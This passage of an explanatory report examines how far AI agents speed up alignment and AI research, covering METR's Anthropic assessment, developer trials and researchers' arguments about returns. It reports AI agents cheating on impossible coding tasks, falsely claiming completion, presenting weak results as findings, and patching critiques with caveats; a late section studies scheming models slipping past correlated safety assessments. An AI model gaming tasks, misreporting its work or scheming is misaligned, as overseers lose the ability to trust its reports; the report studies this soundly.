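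The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar lack of originality when it asked agents to shorten the training of a small language model. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than other models, but every technique that worked resembled something already in the literature. Agents seem good at searching through known methods and combinations of them. If so, their returns should fall sharply once those combinations run out, unless people or better models supply new methods.

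Open-ended research has no fixed score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and separate funds for experiments.

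The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The authors found a few minor results interesting but rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, given up on the ideas too early, and then presented weak negative results as important findings.

These agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in the August experiment. The type of task and its setup can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. AI reviewers did criticize the work of the agents in the Kirgis study, and identified many of the same faults as the human authors. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research. How far results on scored tasks extend to fuzzy ones remains disputed.

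More resources would probably not have made either paper succeed. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both received an extra 24 hours near the end that did not help enough. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Doubling such an agent's budget might produce no additional research effort, so spending is a poor measure of effort in this setting.

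Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them less open to a different approach. Even so, a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

### What a better experiment would vary

None of these designs can measure all three effects of automation. They can detect that it speeds up the curve, since nine agents fitted 800 hours of research into five days. To test whether AI raises the curve, researchers would have to compare progress per unit of human effort with and without AI, from the same starting point. To detect a shift, they would have to estimate λ, β or a ceiling under different conditions. The closest evidence of a shift so far is the effect of separate starting directions in April, which suggests that better coordination can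 increase λ.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about AI speeding up its own development relies on shaky data, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. Alignment researchers could start with problems whose solutions they can score, and change one variable at a time.

| What to vary | What to keep the same | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
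| Number of agents | Total agent-hours and computing power | Crowding (λ) |
| The method that agents start from | Number of agents, hours and computing power | Depletion (β) |
| Number of people | Agents and computing power | Whether AI raises the curve |
| Strength of the model | Number of agents, hours and computing power | Whether better models shift the curve |
| Type of task | Agents and budget | Where the other results apply |

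To measure λ, researchers could compare one agent that works for 900 hours with nine agents that work for 100 hours each. If λ is 1, both make the same progress. If λ is 0.5, the nine agents work only three times as fast as one, so in 100 hours they get as far as the single agent does in 300. At the April cost of $22 per agent-hour, each run would cost about $20,000, and running both setups five times would cost about $200,000. The repeats are necessary because identical runs can produce quite different scores. Using agents from several companies in some of the teams would also show whether different models duplicate each other's work less than copies of the same model do.

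Researchers could measure β by starting new teams from code saved at different stages of an earlier search. If a team needs 10 hours to raise A by 10 percent from an early stage, and 20 hours from a stage where A is twice as high, then the rate of progress in percentage terms has halved and β is 1. The measure of A must be able to keep doubling, so the average number of answers per mistake would work, but the share of the gap recovered would not. Researchers should also count only gains that carry over to a new dataset, or they may instead measure how quickly agents learn the peculiarities of one test.

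The test for model strength has a small precedent. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out the preferences of a hidden AI judge from a limited number of scored examples. They varied the model and the number of examples. Claude Fable 5 beat all the other models when examples were scarce, but the largest number of examples brought it no further improvement, and it levelled off at about the same score as the older Opus 4.6. On this task, the better model needed fewer examples but did not reach a higher score. However, the models did not use all the examples available to them, so Fable 5 might have scored higher in a different set-up.

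Open-ended tasks are the hardest to include because experts need days to grade each result. A modest version could give copies of one agent the same unpublished question with two, six or 18 days to answer it. The agents would need instructions that make them use the extra time, or the longer time limits would test nothing. The original authors could grade the papers without knowing how long each one took. Adding a few drafts by people who had the same amount of time would provide a human comparison and stop the graders from assuming that an AI wrote every paper.

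## Observations of AI-assisted research in laboratories and across science

AI companies use their own models in everyday research, so any benefit should appear in the companies' rate of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for this effect at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Its estimate covers research that makes models more capable, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a safety team. The other evidence comes from staff surveys, trials with programmers and publication records, and the results often conflict.

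### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

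Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
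| Other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the second row depends on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

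METR based its overall judgement on more than this index, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but outsiders can now check only the benchmark trend, which by itself is compatible with almost no acceleration.

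According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers cannot tell whether METR found evidence of steady returns or just no evidence of falling ones.

### How much of the gain came from AI

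METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, and it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. The rest of its reasoning is redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

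Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from training compute, and this would also have sped up progress. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experimental compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent gives a rough estimate of 44 percent for AI's share.

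The disagreement is partly about how much of the gain to credit to AI, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute without AI. But an alignment team that gets AI agents and no additional compute should expect only the part of the gain that comes from labour.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if extra effort, including AI labour, did not cause the faster progress, then progress must have become easier, for example because reinforcement learning turned out to work well. AI labour would speed up the curve, while an unusually productive new method would raise it. METR's public data show faster progress but cannot separate these two causes.

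### From faster researchers to faster progress

A twofold gain in overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so the whole acceleration had to come from better algorithms. These must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
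2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the required gain, which is between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra's guess for October 2026 is about ten times.

Other estimates of the required productivity gain differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, and reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight. Anthropic had claimed that the gain would need to be roughly ten times the one it observed, which would be about 40 times, since its staff reported being four times as productive.

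The last column of the next table converts each figure into the effect of making researchers twice as fast, assuming a power law.

| Source of the estimate | Labour gain needed to double progress | Effect of doubling labour |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, before depletion | 4–9 times | 24–41% faster progress |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 35% |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 26% |
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 14% |

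None of these effects is close to 100 percent, so everyone in the table expects strongly diminishing returns to labour alone. The figures are for people working faster, and hiring more people would probably help less.

### Safety teams

METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, so METR reached no conclusion. This is unfortunate because the division could determine whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research. Greenblatt's exponents give a rough idea of how much the division could matter, but they come from capability research and may not apply to alignment research.

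| Gain in labour from AI | Pace with the same compute | Pace with half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |

The first row might describe a team whose tasks a program can score. The second might describe a team that does mostly fuzzy work, where agents write code but people still have to interpret the results. If new models arrive twice as fast, a team needs to work about twice as fast to keep up. The first team would manage this even with half its compute, while the second would fall behind even with all of its compute.

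Companies could publish better data without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could report both separately for safety teams.

Without such figures, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. In an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the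 company's early warning threshold in July.

METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### What researchers report

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that 12 is close to the tenfold gain in her calculation, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Her figure could easily be half or twice as large, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

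The best evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them is a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, and the developers overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but developers may have kept overestimating the benefit after the slowdown ended.

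METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results of both trials.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

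The later figures probably understate how much time AI saves, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and does not help with the rest, it saves 15 percent of the developer's time. But if the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial shows no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

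Trials of this kind will become less informative as AI improves, since the people and tasks with the most to gain are the first to drop out. Surveys can include them, but are biased towards larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

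The gap between gains in speed and gains in value is a case of diminishing returns. Suppose a researcher used to run the four most useful analyses each week, worth 10 points each, and now runs 12. If the eight new ones are worth 4 points each, the researcher works three times as fast but produces only 1.8 times the value (72 points instead of 40). AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have shown.

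Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the sample size of the company's internal survey and the level of detail and framing of its questions.

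### What companies can count

Counting finished work avoids relying on people's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa converts this into a gain for individual researchers. If they used to spend half their time on coding, and coding can partly replace their other work, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. If AI helps more with unimportant code than important code, the gain is between 2.3 and 2.7 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

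If nothing could replace the half of the work that isn't coding, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in useful code to a factor of two. So an eightfold rise in code means either that the mix of coding and other work can change or that much of the new code is worth less. Verbose code would also inflate the amount counted. In alignment, where choosing and interpreting experiments takes much of the effort, a similar rise in code could bring a smaller gain.

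Merged code has at least passed a company's own review, which is a stricter standard than benchmarks that check only whether code passes its tests. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests on one popular benchmark.

Public discoveries are a stricter measure, because outsiders can confirm them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in pace around January 2026. As quoted by Human Progress, it found a sharp acceleration in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, a moderate one in mathematics and no dramatic one in optimisation. The data end in August 2026 and leave out discoveries that laboratories keep secret. Alignment has no comparable list of confirmed discoveries, so nobody can run the same test on it.

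### AI users across science

The largest study of AI in research, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), used a language model to identify AI-assisted papers among 41.3 million. The model scored 0.875 against experts' labels, on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. According to Physics World, the 41.3 million papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics.

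The University of Chicago reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63 percent reduction in the range of topics studied and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

The threefold difference may overstate the effect of AI. Ambitious and well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, and would have published more anyway. If adopters would have published twice as much as other scientists without AI, its effect is a 1.5-fold gain. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an earlier version of the study, found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers. This makes it less likely that selection explains the whole advantage,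 but early careers are a poor guide to who will be keen on new methods.

Much of the period also predates chatbots, so "using AI" often meant analysing data with older kinds of machine learning. The study provides little evidence about agents that propose and run experiments, and it excludes computer science.

More recent data on output are less encouraging. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on a large preprint server up to June 2026. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, where abstracts and titles also became more alike after November 2022. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author rose, but mostly because papers had more authors. For example, if four people who each write one paper a year start listing one another as coauthors, each is credited with four papers a year even though the group still produces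 only four in total.

### Why fewer topics bring diminishing returns sooner

Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* explains that AI may draw researchers towards the areas with the most data. The easy results in those areas then run out sooner. Suppose a field divides its effort equally among equally promising topics, and the marginal return in each depends on how much work has already been done on it. If the field works on 4.63 percent fewer topics, its marginal return falls to any given level after 4.63 percent less total effort, and if it works on half as many, after half the effort.

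The measured narrowing is therefore a minor problem compared with the increase in output. If everyone worked three times as fast on the original topics, marginal returns would fall to the same level in 33 percent of the time. The narrowing would shorten that time only to about 32 percent.

Alignment research could narrow much more. Agents have done best on tasks whose outcomes can be graded, and in experiments they tend to settle on a few methods. Suppose six equally important subareas have each received the same amount of effort, and agents then triple the total in three of them. If returns are logarithmic, the next unit of work is worth three times as much in the other three. People would do more good by moving to the subareas where agents are least useful, but the agents' tools and quick results may draw them to the subareas where agents are most useful.

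### The load on reviewers

Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, points out in *AI won't fix a broken system* that someone has to check the additional papers. He compares faster research to a wider motorway that still leads to the same tollbooth.

The figures from Hao and colleagues give an idea of how much the reviewing load could grow. Teams that used AI were about 19 percent smaller, so each paper had fewer authors who could review other papers in return. If every scientist published three times as many papers in teams of that size, each would have to write 3.7 times as many reviews. If AI actually increases output only 1.5-fold, the load would still almost double.

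Journals and conferences could respond by asking for fewer reviews per paper, which would let more errors through. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of unsound papers and accept all the sound ones. If 20 of 100 submissions are unsound, 4 of the 84 accepted papers are wrong, or about 5 percent. If AI raises submissions to 300 and half are unsound, 30 of the 180 accepted papers are wrong, or about 17 percent. The number of sound papers rises from 80 to 150, but readers can trust each accepted paper less. Tired reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of the unsound papers.

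The Kirgis study, which included AI reviewers, suggests that AI could do some of the reviewing. This could help alignment research in particular, because many of its results appear in blog posts and company reports without journal review, so for now each reader has to check them alone.

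## Researchers' arguments about work that is hard to divide or to check

The best data on research returns come from work that people can split up and score. Many alignment researchers think the most important work in their field is hard to split up, hard to score or both. Their arguments rest mostly on experience and reasoning, but each implies something testable about the returns curve.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

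Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group best known for agent foundations, has argued that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time, which means a λ of 1. Soares observed that each new person able to lead research took a new direction and did not speed up anyone else's work. Assistants could perhaps double a leader's speed. Soares had tried several ways to get leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

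In his simplest model, every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years. Adding a tenth leader then saves no time, so λ is zero. But this result depends on every approach taking equally long. Critics replied that if the times vary at random, adding leaders makes it more likely that one finishes early. The next table compares the average wait for the first success under three assumptions, in each of which a single leader takes 30 years on average.

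| Leaders on separate paths | Always 30 years | Random time (exponential) | At least 10 years, plus a random time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |

In the third column, leaders who never speak to each other save as much time as a team whose work stacks perfectly. The last column is probably more realistic. In it, adding a second leader saves ten years, while going from four leaders to ten saves only three.

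Separate paths are useful even if most of them fail. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a solution in time, five paths give a 41 percent chance of at least one solution and ten give 65 percent. An eleventh adds 3.5 percentage points, about a third of the 10 points the first added.

Soares's evidence comes from a handful of theorists, and it has other possible explanations. One is that few researchers have the management skill to persuade independent thinkers to cooperate. Another is that alignment forums tend to reward new ideas, while researchers who publish in academic journals are under pressure to build on published work. If factors like these keep λ low, funders may be able to raise it. If two leading theorists merged their programmes and then solved problems on which both had been stuck, that would be a sign that Soares is wrong.

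### Work that needs serial time

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these into 180 five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

Twenty people would need 50 years to finish, and 40 would need 25, with four of them on the long pieces and the other 36 doing five short pieces each. A forty-first person would save no time, so λ is 1 up to 40 people and zero beyond that. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal in this model, even if that research completes all the divisible work.

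Under this model, hiring can still help. Soares suggests that only a tenth of the people working on the divisible part would do the job correctly, and only half the time. The field would then need 720 people to match the 36 in the example. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 technical staff, so on these invented numbers the field has not yet reached the size at which adding people stops helping.

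Soares expects λ to differ between subareas. Evaluations should be easy to divide, because many people can observe the behaviour of current models at the same time. He thinks theoretical work on minds and optimisation is hard to divide, because a field may have to train a new generation on a half-right framework before anyone can see what is wrong with it.

One reader of the post noted that its examples of serial work all come from mathematics and theory, and said wartime technology suggests that engineers can divide their work much more easily. Another answered that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, although many engineers could help once someone finds a workable framework. If so, λ is low now but will rise after that breakthrough, and a funder should save some money until then.

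A further reply is that the field may not need a complete theory. If today's methods can align the next generation of models, and those models help researchers align the one after, practical know-how may be enough. This requires alignment methods to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, which in practice probably means developers must agree not to build models they cannot yet align.

AI agents could shorten serial work by thinking faster than people, but adding more agents would not shorten it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists wrongly model research as speeding up without limit as researchers are added. In Trammell's model, usable effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that people or agents can divide, coordinate and recombine with current tools. Better tools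 raise that limit.

Trammell expects the switch from people to agents to cause a sharp, one-time increase in how many researchers can work on a problem before adding more stops helping, because new copies of a model need no training and can share code and experiment logs. But copies also share their biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Researchers could measure the limit for agents by giving larger and larger groups the same problem for a fixed period, then check whether better coordination tools change it. This test would need a problem whose solutions can be scored, so the results would reveal little about the theoretical work that worries Soares.

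### Incentives to choose easier problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field's growth has mostly added people who work on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting the information a model holds even when its sensors or reports mislead people. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Over many such cases, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not debate matters. Companies strengthen this effect by adopting whichever theory of alignment is easiest to combine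 with building AI quickly.

This claim is about who does the work, and if it is right, λ can look much lower than it is. Suppose a field grows from 100 people to 600, but the number working on its hardest problems grows only from 30 to 40. Even if those people's efforts add up fully, progress on the hard problems speeds up by only a third. Anyone who compared that with the sixfold growth in headcount would calculate a λ of 0.16 and might wrongly blame crowding. The marginal return to a typical recruit would be close to zero, but it would still be high for someone who could work on the hardest problems. Wentworth thinks such recruits have roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate.

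The post assumes that most researchers avoid the hard problems, though it acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Agent foundations has far fewer papers than interpretability, which is consistent with that assumption, but the same would be true if the hard problems were simply intractable. Debate is also a doubtful example of an easy problem. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that work on debate at Google DeepMind has been slow despite strong teams, partly because the AI judges made the same mistakes as each other.

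Funders could test Wentworth's account by paying some highly skilled people to work on a hard problem for several years without asking for early results. If these people achieved no more than those on ordinary grants, something other than incentives would probably be limiting progress.

Researchers who work on easier problems often reply that their work will make near-term AI safe enough to help with the harder ones. Whether they are right depends on how much alignment research AI can do.

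### If researchers' time is scarce

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude already does almost all the coding for research, runs standard experiments and reads most of the transcripts in which researchers look for bad behaviour. He argues that automating such work would let each researcher do much more, because decisions that depend on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and results matter, take up only a very small fraction of researchers' time.

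A poll in the essay suggests a modest gain at that stage. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. This means the tools were worth about as much to them as having 11 to 33 percent more people. The true value may be lower, because managers would first give up the staff who contributed least.

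Leike expects the largest gains where researchers can measure progress, as they already can in weak-to-strong generalisation and some other work on scalable oversight. They can score alignment training with automated audits and control with automated attacks. For other subareas, people could write a scoring guide and keep improving it until agents can no longer cheat. If research taste remains scarce, agents could try many ideas, including poor ones, and replicate the most interesting results.

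People would still have to decide what agents should optimise. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need to be chosen again for each model, because the old tasks are easier for stronger models. Designing evaluations could therefore become the bottleneck. Automation would then speed up progress in each subarea only to the extent that its measurements can be trusted.

Leike's position has shifted on how easy research is to check. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he was optimistic partly because he thought evaluating work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. Anthropic had its agents work on scalable oversight because progress there could help people supervise this fuzzier work.

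Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and, by Leike's account, made little progress. He suspects that the fuzzy tasks with known answers did not benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods had nothing to improve.

The most worrying evidence against Leike's case would be audit scores that kept rising while models misbehaved just as often in real use. His case would also weaken if teams with fully automated engineering ran many more experiments but did not produce more findings that other researchers used.

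### If good questions are scarce

Africa accepts that AI is taking over the technical work but concludes that this work was not the main constraint. Africa's note sorts alignment research into four categories and gives forecasts from March 2026.

| Category | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical work | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
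| Open-ended technical work | Working out what a feature inside a model represents | Increasingly automated, more slowly in theory than in experiments |
| Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold gain from AI as a brainstorming partner |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably last to be automated |

In the third category, a model can suggest 20 possible definitions, but a person still has to recognise the one that captures the original concern. Three of the five research agendas that Africa considered still lacked precise questions to work on. Africa expects no major change before about September 2027, and calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin".

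The argument implies that returns to senior researchers will rise. Suppose a project takes one month to formulate and five months to carry out. A senior researcher who does both finishes two projects a year. If AI carries out the projects almost instantly, the same person can finish 12, or 24 if AI also doubles the speed of formulation. A junior researcher who only carries out other people's plans would then add almost nothing. The increase from two projects to 24 will not make the senior researcher's output 12 times as valuable, though, because the researcher probably chose the two best questions first. Africa recommends that funders stop paying for implementation and look for people with good judgement instead.

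This is compatible with Leike's observation that taste takes little time. A task can take one hour a week and still limit everything else if few people can do it well. Research teams could find out which constraint limits them by counting the well-formulated questions waiting to be investigated. A long queue would support Leike, because more labour would shorten it. If the queue is empty, Africa is right that there would be little for more labour to do.

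Some of the forecasts may already be too cautious. Africa expected mathematical theory to lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental work, partly because the best models solved only about half of the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd reported in his October 2026 review of AI forecasts that models had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath by September. But those problems are fully specified, so the result does not test whether AI can formulate good questions. The central claim would be wrong if senior researchers began to adopt definitions that AI had proposed and chosen without their help.

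### If institutions are the constraint

A position paper at ICML 2026, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, argues that useful automated research depends on institutional capacity, which people have to build, and that neither labour nor the intelligence of the models is the main obstacle. It therefore disputes the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from this idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

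In terms of the Jones law, organisations would determine how much of the available AI labour becomes effective research effort. A laboratory that needs a year to set up secure computing, review procedures and independent checks would miss most of a 12-month period, however good its agents were. Organisational limits should matter most in safeguards, evaluations and alignment training, where researchers need access to the newest models and developers have to adopt the results, and least in agent foundations, where a few people can work with almost no equipment.

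According to Africa, Anthropic thinks its automation is still held back mainly by agents' lack of context and tools. The company has responded with shared documents and better software. This supports the view that organisation matters, but it also suggests that a determined company can remove some barriers quickly. A direct test would be to give several organisations the same agents and computing budget. If they all made similar progress, and that progress rose with each new model, institutions would be a minor constraint.

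### Errors that reviewers do not catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a more serious problem, in which a large amount of research that looks successful leads people to trust a dangerous model. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, all of the UK AI Security Institute, consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to judge the next. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the model, and it helps to assess its own successor.

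Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could produce a confident assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside the risks that agents sabotage the programme or that nobody finds a solution.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even if they cannot write down a rule for it. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement goes wrong systematically, and a safety assessment depends on at least two of these. Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and must judge how well the results predict real behaviour. They must then combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may have the same source.

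People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because a developer could deploy a misaligned model before anyone notices the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Later, agents may use arguments that no person can follow, or invent a flawed measure of alignment, which would put the same flaw in every study that used it.

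Current models' errors are often easy to catch, but they are common on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples.

A simple calculation shows how more research can make an assessment less reliable. Suppose that a model has a 50 percent chance of being a schemer, and that all the studies of it rely on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being false. An honest model always passes a study. A schemer passes half the time if the assumption is true and every time if it is false.

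| Studies the model passes | Risk of scheming, if researchers ignore the shared assumption | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | almost zero | 9.1% |

After the tenth study, researchers who treat the results as independent underestimate the risk about 90-fold, even though no single study contains a mistake. Further studies make them more confident, but the actual risk cannot fall below 9.1 percent as long as every study depends on the same assumption.

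This is an extreme form of diminishing returns. An eleventh study of the same kind would lower the actual risk by 0.04 percentage points. A study that a schemer would pass half the time whether or not the assumption was true would lower it by 4.4 points, over 100 times as much. Automating the original kind of study would achieve the maximum risk reduction sooner without increasing it, while a new kind of evidence would increase that maximum.

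The volume of AI research adds to the difficulty. Lermen (*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about one ten-thousandth of that. Most of the text would not need reading, but someone has to decide which parts do. If an agent picks the most important papers, reviewers have less evidence to combine but must trust the agent's choice.

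Pfau had earlier made part of this argument to Leike in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on one model loses this protection. He also wrote that small judgements occur throughout the work, from the design of the code to the choice of what to plot, so nobody can check them all. Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry but replied that most small judgements do not matter much. He added that people would still evaluate the important results for some time, and could adjust their instructions to the agents to avoid errors they had noticed. This would not prevent errors that people miss.

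The danger should be smallest in adversarial robustness and safeguards, where a successful attack is clear evidence that a defence has failed, and greater in interpretability and evaluations, where researchers have to decide what a result means. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could support or refute their argument. One team could hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. Non-experts could also use agents to work on research problems that experts have already solved, as long as the agents have not seen the answers. The argument would be much weaker if reviewers caught as many errors in AI research as in human research, and still did so as the work became harder.

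### Automating empirical work first

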